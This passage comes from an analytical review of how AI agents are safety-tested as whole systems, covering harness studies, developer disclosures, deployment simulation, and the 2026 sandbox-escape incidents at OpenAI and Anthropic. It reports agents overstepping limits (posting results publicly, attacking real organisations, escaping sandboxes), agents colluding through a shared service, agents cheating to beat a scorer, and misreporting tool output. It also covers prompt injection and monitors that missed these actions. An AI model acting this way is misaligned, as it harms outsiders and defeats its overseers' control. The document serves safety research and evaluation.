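*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an integrated test by giving agents real software. The agents worked on an isolated computer with a command line, a web browser and local copies of office websites, while other AI models played colleagues and customers. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 356 tasks. Among runs that reached a risky point, 49 to 73 per cent were unsafe. In one task, several models made a company's private code public because a dismissed employee asked them to.

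Between 35 and 49 per cent of the runs failed before the agent reached a risky point, for instance because it could not log in. This makes an incompetent agent look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 was unsafe in 49 per cent of the runs that reached a risky point, but in only about 30 per cent of all runs. If a later version could log in reliably, its unsafe rate across all runs could rise even if its judgement stayed the same. The AI judge that scored the runs was also lenient. In a sample of 100 runs, it called 36 per cent unsafe, while human raters called 72 per cent unsafe. Like Cartagena and Teixeira, these researchers had no text-only runs, so their figures measure how safe the assembled agents were but not how much less safe they were than their models.

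### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Some harnesses can now change themselves after each job by saving a lesson in memory, rewording their instructions or adding a tool, and the agent keeps these changes for later jobs. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether two such changes that are each harmless alone can cause harm together.

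In an invented example, a harness has a rule that anyone in the authorised group may use any listed bank account. One update to the instructions adds Bob to the group, and another to the memory adds an account called BoA to the list.

| Bob in the group | BoA on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bob has no access, and there is no BoA account to reach |
| Yes | No | Bob has access, but the BoA account is not available |
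| No | Yes | The BoA account is available, but Bob has no access |
| Yes | Yes | Bob can use the BoA account |

A reviewer who checked each update against the original harness would approve both. The harm appears only in the last row, and is similar to the case in Spera's theorem, where capabilities are safe separately but unsafe together. As with the forwarded telephone call, no single part is faulty. The harness has no record that Bob should not use this account.

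To look for real cases, Zhang and colleagues used four published methods to generate updates to memory, instructions, skills (saved procedures) and tools, without trying to make them harmful. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-32B. For each request and each pair of updates, they ran the four configurations in the table. They kept a case only if the first three runs were safe and each update alone left the agent able to do its job. They then counted how often the fourth run was unsafe across three collections of test tasks.

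| Test collection | Pairs that qualified | Unsafe only together | Triples that qualified | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 of 600 | 22 (14%) | 138 | 15 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 of 182 | 2 (18%) | Too few | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 of 1,362 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The tests of triples covered all eight combinations of the three updates and required the seven smaller ones to pass. Fifteen triples on AgentDojo passed every test of single updates and pairs but failed when all three updates were present.

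Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating their runs or state how much randomness they allowed the model, so chance alone could have produced the pattern in these counts. If updates never interacted and the agent misbehaved in 14 per cent of runs of any kind, about 64 per cent of cases would pass the first three runs by luck, and 14 per cent of those would fail the fourth, which matches the rate in the AgentDojo results. Passing seven runs is not much better protection, because an agent that misbehaves at random once in ten runs will pass seven in a row 48 per cent of the time.

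The researchers partly address this problem by checking each run's tool calls and effects, as well as its safety score, for evidence that the harm came from the combination. On AgentDojo, however, every pair combined a new tool with a new memory or new instructions. If the harm came from misusing the new tool, the two runs without it could not have shown that harm, and the only informative comparison was a single run with only the tool added. Repeating that run twenty times would help, because an agent that misuses the tool in 14 per cent of runs would pass all twenty only about 5 per cent of the time.

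The 22 AgentDojo failures also come from 60 variants of a single banking request, about calculating a refund, with the same single tool update, so they may reflect only one or two faults. The 2 failures in 11 cases on Agent-SafetyBench are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that they were not estimating how common such failures are in deployed systems, and their results are poor evidence of that, though they are good evidence that such failures are possible.

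The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. If memory, instructions and tools each have ten saved versions, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples to test, and each new version adds 120 more combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that watches the running agent and checks only the combinations involved in its next action. It reduced the AgentDojo failures from 22 to 2. Retesting the whole harness after each update left 6 failures, because a test run may never use the dangerous updates together. However, the monitor judged actions by the same criterion the researchers used to score them, which an operator would rarely have.

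### Several models in one system

Some systems pass a decision through several AI models, or several copies of one model with different roles. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, examined how much the arrangement of the models matters. They invented 5,760 loan applications and four roles (consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager). In one arrangement, the roles considered each application in turn, each read the earlier opinions, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders.

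With a small Llama model in every role, the share of loans approved ranged from 36 to 95 per cent depending only on the order. With Llama 3.1 70B it ranged from 72 to 93 per cent. When the four roles voted separately and a fifth copy of the model made the final decision, the small model approved 98 per cent of all loans and 95 per cent of those for applicants with the worst credit. The larger model still distinguished good credit from bad.

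Testing each role alone could not have predicted the outcome, because the outcome changed with the order while the components stayed the same. Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on the arrangement and not on the model, but their results contradict this: replacing the small model with the large one cut the spread between orders from 59 to about 22 percentage points. Some numbers in their main text also disagree with their detailed results, which give the wider ranges quoted here. Approval rates also don't measure harm. A developer could apply the finding by choosing one order, testing it, and treating any change to it as a new deployed configuration.

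### Small models and mock tools

Most of the experiments with matched conditions used models that researchers can download, which are usually smaller than companies' flagship models. A single repeatable failure in a small model is enough to refute a general claim, such as that a model which refuses in chat will also refuse to act, but it doesn't show how often a different model will fail. Size is a poor predictor of failure here, because Qwen3-14B did far worse than Command R, which has half as many parameters, while Llama, with five times as many as Qwen, fell between them. Rates also vary with the setting for the same model. Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in 57 per cent of its runs in the simulated bank, and made unsafe calls for 29 per cent of the harmful requests that Gupta and colleagues gave it.

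Simplified tests can bias the results in either direction. Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools returned all their data to anyone who asked, so their counts included attempts that a well-protected database would have refused. Most of the tests also gave the agent a short task and a handful of tools, with no memory from earlier work, which leaves out many of the ways parts can interact. The models in these studies have aged quickly, and newer ones may be better at refusing harmful actions or at completing them. The method therefore transfers to new agents better than the findings do. A developer can run the same requests several times each, with and without the harness, on the agent it intends to release.

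### Harnesses that made agents safer

The parts around a model can also improve its behaviour. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the safety wording reduced forbidden calls by all six models. When they added guards that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned, the share of runs that leaked personal details fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about ten points. The guards therefore made the assembled system safer without measurably improving the models.

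*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests a simpler remedy for agents that sometimes pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Without help, Qwen3-8B used an over-powerful tool too early in 57 per cent of tasks. Labelling each tool with its level of access reduced this to 41 per cent, and adding an instruction reduced it to 16 per cent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The share of tasks in which it used a risky tool at some point fell only from 70 to 63 per cent, so the labels mostly delayed the risky choice.

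The best evidence that a harness may make little difference comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). This preregistered study ran six leading models through 60,112 scored tests for bias, untruthful answers, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The average safety score fell by 0.8 points both in a harness where the model alternated between reasoning and acting and in one where several agents worked together. That is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set as equivalent to no change.

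The remaining harness split each question into pieces for separate copies of the model and lowered the average by 7.3 points. Gringras traced much of this drop to the splitting step, which removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions before most copies saw them. Even without a harness, changing a question's format shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points. A harness can therefore change a score by changing the test, which is a reason to be careful with all before-and-after comparisons in this field. His tests also required answers rather than actions, so they don't contradict the results on forbidden tool calls.

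The averages were small, but the models differed widely. On the same sycophancy questions, with the same splitting harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents in a sealed environment. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, the models' safety ranking changed substantially from one harness to another. A developer who chooses the model with the best safety score may therefore end up with a less safe agent than the second-ranked model would have produced in the same harness.

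## Surveys of what AI developers test before release

The experiments on harnesses give developers good reason to test the agent they intend to release as well as the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025, and found very little about tests of the agents themselves.

### What developers disclose

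Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30. These were general-purpose agents that the public could use without programming skills, that could take several actions on their own, and that had many users or came from a major company. They included 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, but ran no tests themselves.

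| What public documents contained | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Any results from the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One case study in the paper mentions only two, but the findings and the discussion both name four. Most other chat assistants relied on documents about the underlying model. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety and testing, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were blank, which was 59 per cent of all the blanks in the Index. The share of safety entries left blank was highest for business platforms, at 66 per cent, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44 per cent.

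Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and kept "None" for confirmed absence. A company marked "None found" might have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, for example to avoid helping attackers. But the researchers also gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23 per cent replied in any form, and four sent substantive comments. A company with good results could easily have mentioned them, so the silence is weak evidence that some had none to mention, though it doesn't show how many.

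The difference matters less to a customer deciding whether to let an agent into its accounts, because the customer usually has to rely on published evidence, even if the developer used private evidence when deciding to release the agent.

The sample also favours large companies. Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field and those that AI companies use only internally, and they warn that smaller developers may behave differently.

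### Who holds the assembled agent

The parts of an AI agent often come together for the first time when a customer switches it on, whereas Boeing could send Starliner's electronics to Denver and connect them to the rocket's systems. Among the agents in the Index, only those from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers ran on their makers' own models, and most of the others relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Twenty of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and nine let customers choose between models from different companies. A platform that offers three models and ten optional tools allows 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, combinations, and customers' instructions add further variation.

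Staufer and colleagues compare three agents whose makers control different amounts of the whole system. Perplexity makes an AI search service and the Comet browser, and HubSpot sells sales and marketing software.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's own | Mainly other companies' | OpenAI's |
| Instructions | OpenAI's, plus the user's request | Perplexity's, plus the user's request | HubSpot's templates, which the customer fills in |
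| Human approval | Needed for sensitive steps, such as paying | None once a task has started | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Surroundings | OpenAI's virtual computer and outside websites | The user's browser and outside websites | The customer's databases and tools |
| Published safety tests of the agent | A system card | None found | An outside security test, without results |

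OpenAI controls enough of ChatGPT Agent to test nearly all of it, but doesn't control the websites the agent visits. Perplexity likewise controls its Comet browser but not the websites Comet visits. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety results for Comet itself, which was among the most autonomous agents in the Index.

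Breeze is the case where it is hardest to say who should run the missing test. OpenAI can test the model but does not know which databases a HubSpot customer will connect. HubSpot can test its templates but cannot foresee what each customer will write in them or which actions will skip approval. The customer has the complete agent but cannot inspect the model. In the language of contracts, each company can check its own guarantee, but no company is responsible for comparing its guarantees with another's assumptions. The model that requested secret credentials because it relied on the tools to have their own access controls is an example of a mismatch that can go undetected.

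The customer is therefore often the only party that can test the whole system as deployed, and usually has the least experience designing such tests. These tests need not be expensive, because the tools can be simulated. A platform could supply a standard set of harmful requests and mock tools, which each customer could use to test its own configuration after every change.

### One system card, three releases

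Few developers have as many of a system's parts as OpenAI does, so its documents show how much one company can test with little help from others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three releases from September 2026. The first was Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. A week later OpenAI released dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot takes on recurring work and reports to its user by email, text message or Slack.

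The table sorts the tests by how much of the product they included. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Codex is OpenAI's harness for programming.

| What ran | Astra | Sol and Luna | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without production safeguards | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Astra's results reused |
| Model with tools, without production safeguards | Tasks with blocked actions or forbidden shortcuts, simulated office work | Tasks with blocked actions or forbidden shortcuts; office work not stated | Astra's tests repeated with simulated deadlines of up to a year |
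| Model in a product harness or with production safeguards | Jailbreaks against the model and safeguards together, simulated coding work in Codex | Simulated coding work in Codex for Sol; jailbreaks against the safeguards not stated | Malicious emails, office work and changing permissions in the dots harness; biological safeguards not stated |

One of the office tests shows how leaving out part of the harness can change a score. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous tasks in simulated email, sales and project software, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. It ran the tasks with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions that tell an agent when to stop and ask the user, which users get by default. The policy cut the share of tasks with a bad outcome from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for the newer Astra.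 A test without the policy would have made Sol look more than twice as dangerous as the product that customers used.

OpenAI reused many of Astra's results for dots and checked a sample of them in the new harness. The safeguards blocked 87.5 per cent of high-risk hacking requests in the dots harness and 85 per cent in Codex. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence about a component, since a mismatch in the sample would have given OpenAI a reason not to rely on the rest. The sample covered hacking and several kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI does not report repeating the tests of its biological safeguards.

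The most demanding test of dots used email. In each run, an AI attacker wrote 166 of the 500 messages the agent received and tried to make the agent reveal private information or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded in 100 runs, so at 95 per cent confidence an attack of this kind would succeed in fewer than about 3 per cent of runs. The malicious emails within a run came from the same attacker and reached the same agent, so the 16,600 emails were not independent trials, which would have supported a much stronger claim.

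Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy and repeated selected scenarios. OpenAI does not state whether the 100 email runs used the old policy or the new one. Gill and colleagues advise assessing every change made to a spacecraft after its last integrated test, and that advice applies here.

OpenAI chose these tests, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of a "misconfiguration" in the original runs.

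### Testing one configuration and shipping another

Developers often have good reason to switch safeguards off in a test, because finding out what a model could do for an attacker who got past them requires a different configuration from finding out what the product will do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to create biological threats. Experts' most common answers were right 80 per cent of the time. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it refused to answer many questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90 per cent. The lower score describes the model with its refusals intact. OpenAI used the higher one, a cautious upper limit on the model's knowledge, when deciding how much protection the model needed.

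SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, measured Astra's biological abilities with the classifiers (programs that scan requests and replies for dangerous content) turned off. Separately, it tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

The two kinds of result are easy to confuse when a report leaves out the configuration. In its account of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, OpenAI does not state whether the cyber classifiers were on. The institute gave a pre-release version of Astra hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools, so no real systems were at risk. In some runs Astra attacked open-source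 software projects outside the exercise, for instance by inventing identities, making useful contributions to win the developers' trust, and then submitting malicious code. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the harness's instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when a small addition more explicitly ruled out using it.

If the classifiers were off, the results are evidence of what the model will sometimes do without them, but they do not measure how often customers would see such attacks. If the classifiers were on, they failed to stop the attacks, which would be worse for customers.

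The published figures cannot be combined to give the rate for customers. Multiplying the 12 per cent by the 15 per cent of high-risk requests that got past the safeguards in Codex gives about 2 per cent, but this assumes that the classifiers were off in the institute's runs and that the safeguards would stop these attacks as often as they stopped those requests. An attack disguised as helpful contributions is probably harder to recognise than an open request for a hacking tool. The institute was also unsure how much Astra's frequent suspicion that the environment was simulated had affected its actions. A more useful test would run the same exercises with the classifiers off and again with them on.

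Astra did better in OpenAI's own test. The company gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in surrounding infrastructure that the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the figures as 48 per cent and zero, and stated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had run without production safeguards. In another set of hacking exercises, Astra attacked a forbidden target in 12 per cent of runs, so neither result alone is a sound basis for deciding whether to release it.

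A stripped-down test configuration can itself be dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company was running a more dangerous configuration than its customers were. Evaluating an agent that can reach the internet also means deploying it, so the decision to run a test should take into account the harm it could do to outsiders.

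Even the shipped product has several configurations. OpenAI relaxes some of its cyber restrictions for approved security workers. Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw with this wider access, compared with 2.4 per cent with standard access. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, but not when a customer's software reaches the model through the Chat Completions interface. Results from tests that include the monitor therefore do not apply to agents built on that interface. A system card would be more useful if it labelled each result with the version, harness, safeguards and kind of access.

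### Behaviour over time

Research papers have the same gap as the developers' disclosures. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt with how agents behave on tasks. Only 14 dealt mainly with temporal validity, the paper's term for whether evidence about an agent remains true as its memory, software and surroundings change.

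These counts don't measure the papers' quality, and 14 excellent studies could be worth more than 105 poor ones. One reviewer did the screening, and about half of the records found in only one database came from IEEE Xplore, which covers engineering. The IEEE Xplore search included "drift", a common term for gradual change in a system's behaviour, but the main search of the other databases did not, so it may have missed relevant papers. It would have had to miss a great many to close a gap of 105 to 14. Mirto and colleagues also argue that developers should test whole sequences of actions in context as well as isolated components. They present this as their interpretation of the field, and the counts alone could not establish it.

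OpenAI's tests of dots, published six months after the period the survey covers, are an attempt to fill part of the gap. In some of them, Astra had a clock, the ability to wait, and a deadline of four minutes to a year. It worked around a warning in 15 to 17 per cent of runs at every deadline. But Astra used less simulated time when it had a year, and OpenAI cautions that its slightly better score at that deadline may reflect less engagement with the task. A simulated year also leaves out much of what a real year would bring, such as accumulated notes, new correspondents and software updates.

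A more informative test gave dots a series of related tasks in one persistent environment. The limits on what the agent could do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, so the agent had to work them out from records and context. Testers flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of cases with seven tasks and 19.7 per cent with twelve. They found no severe violations.

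If every task carried the same risk, the first figure would imply about 1.3 per cent per task and about 14 per cent over twelve tasks. The observed rate over twelve tasks was higher, so the risk may grow as the agent's history lengthens, although chance could explain the difference if OpenAI ran few series. Even at a steady 1.3 per cent, an agent would have a roughly 70 per cent chance of overstepping at least once in 100 such tasks. Everyday work should produce fewer violations, because OpenAI designed these tasks to make the limits hard to follow. But an always-on agent will soon pass a hundred tasks, and the longest series in the test had twelve.

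## Simulated and limited release of AI systems

When asked to test a complete system before release, developers of AI systems argue that nobody can copy the real setting, in which millions of people make requests that no tester foresaw. They say a company should instead imitate that setting as well as it can, release the system to a few people under monitoring, and widen the release as it learns. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published accounts of both the imitation and the limited release. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

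### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its imitation of a release Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in service, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
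3. Search the new replies, with automated tools, for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle the instructions by which another AI model will grade the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. The counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

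The last step is the most valuable because it lets outsiders check whether a developer's pre-release claims were right. Most safety tests produce a score that later experience cannot confirm or refute.

The researchers tried the method on four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to false claims about what a tool had returned. The sample covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, the Codex programming agent and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, so it left out most of the work that agents do.

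The table gives five of the twenty rates, per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
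| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The researchers first tested whether the simulation's forecasts got the direction of change right, comparing them with OpenAI's standard test, which consists of past requests that led earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and the standard test in 7 (54 per cent). For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the standard test in 9, so neither did much better than chance. The standard test covers only some of the twenty behaviours. Across all twenty, the simulation predicted the direction of about 84 per cent of the larger changes.

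Forecasts of the rates were rougher. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 when the true rate was 10, and worst errors roughly ten times that size. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common than forecast.

A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it was no better overall on the researchers' preregistered measure. The researchers point out that it won 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those cases, and nobody can identify them until after the release, so a manager deciding whether to release the model could not have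 known which forecast to trust.

The forecasts in the table were also made after the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured their own method. They disclose all of this, which makes the study more credible than most company research, but testing forecasts fixed before another release would give better evidence.

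The method's clearest advantage is with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classed 5.4 per cent of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones and 99 to 100 per cent of the records from OpenAI's ordinary tests.

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. The researchers expected to notice kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed only if they occur in at least 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and only if the automated search never overlooks a kind that appears ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

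### When the tools are simulated too

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. These differences are hardest to remove when the model uses tools, because a tool's output depends on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original conversation. A candidate model with access to the live versions could do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

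The researchers therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools' replies, and tested it on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff. At first, a third model shown a real continuation and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the files from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The third model's error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

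This result is less reassuring than it looks because the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4 and may have shared blind spots about what a real tool would return. The simulator also does best when the new model makes the same request as the old one, because it can copy the recorded reply. Williams and colleagues concede that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, but those are the runs developers most need to preview.

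People outside OpenAI have even less data for predicting how its models will misbehave. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private ones, to forecast how often a model would misbehave. The average forecast was within a factor of about three of the real rate, but the errors for six agent-related kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The public conversations were mostly short chats, so they contained few of the situations in which an agent goes wrong.

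Even a perfect replay would cover only one reply at a time. The researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns of a chat, but that result is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for a day, because its early decisions shape the situations it faces later.

### A failure caught in limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff monitored access to the model. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. In one case it posted a research result on a public website, although its instructions were to report only inside the company. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests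 had not revealed this behavior.

OpenAI explained that its controls judged one action at a time. Over a long task, each action can look acceptable even though together they lead to something the user would have forbidden. Boeing's engineers had a similar problem when they tested Starliner's flight in segments.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the observed failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can halt the session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. To check the monitor, staff replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious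 evasion of the safeguards since.

This episode is the strongest support on record for limited release. The failures happened among employees, and the company noticed them and developed better tests than it could have designed beforehand. How much better is unclear, since OpenAI gives no figures for what the safeguards caught or missed. Staff also tried the safeguards on the failures that had prompted them, which is weak evidence about how they would handle new types of failure. At least one failure described as "low severity" was harmless only by luck. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it did anything.

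### Tests that reached real organisations

The setup a developer uses to test a model is itself a system assembled from parts, including the model, the tasks, the scoring program, the closed computer environment (the sandbox) in which the model acts, and whatever monitoring the developer switches on. Testers at AT&T found more faults in their test laboratory than in the code under test, but those faults mostly wasted their time. When the model is an agent that can attack computers, a fault in the test setup can harm people outside the test.

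OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, a day after its account of the long-task model, that its models had broken into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking exercises. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had left out its product safeguards, including those it had just described for long tasks. It relied instead on isolating the models in sandboxes that had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software through an internal service. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's servers looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

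OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, according to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). What failed was a combination of conditions:

- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.
- The main model involved rarely gave up. Training had rewarded some of its attempts to cheat.
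- The agents shared the service that supplied software, and used it to exchange messages, although the testers had meant them to work separately.
- Many agents had already worked out the answers, but believed that the scoring program would reject an answer found by cheating. They went on attacking to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not contain.
- The monitors that read models' reasoning during much of OpenAI's other work were not running.

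A hard exercise, a persistent model and a shared service together produced an attack that ran for days, though any one of them alone would probably have done little harm.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand very long records. They gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information, but state that, apart from the exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the attack.

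That response had been slow. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. When the shared service broke down in early July, the people who repaired it did not know what those signs meant, so they rebuilt it and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems, and the next day its investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face.

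OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This calculation may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

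The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines, which an outside partner called Irregular had set up, did have access. Neither company knew, because of a misunderstanding between them. Only Irregular could ensure that the machines had no internet access, and nobody compared Anthropic's instructions with Irregular's setup.

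The models therefore had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In one set of runs, the attacks hit a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copying passwords and reaching several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, a model published a harmful program, which ran on 15 real computers in the hour before the website hosting it took it down. When the three models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on, the second convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds the pattern mildly encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

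In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found test runs that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records that found nothing else as serious. It also mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of an Anthropic model. METR (2026) has so far found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders in its evaluations, but it describes its search as an initial scan.

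The two companies' failures call for different remedies. Anthropic could have found the connection before the first run with a simple test, in which a harmless program tried to open a public web page from inside the sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same test, because it was closed until the models found flaws that nobody knew about. Only someone watching the runs could have caught that. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the models in the incident.

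### Small, visible and reversible

OpenAI concludes from its long-task model that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Testing must therefore continue into a limited release, with monitoring and the means to pause. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since delay has drawbacks and nobody has proposed a laboratory test that would have covered everything the long-task model did. But a limited release is a test on real people and systems, so it is reasonable only if any harm will be small, visible and reversible.

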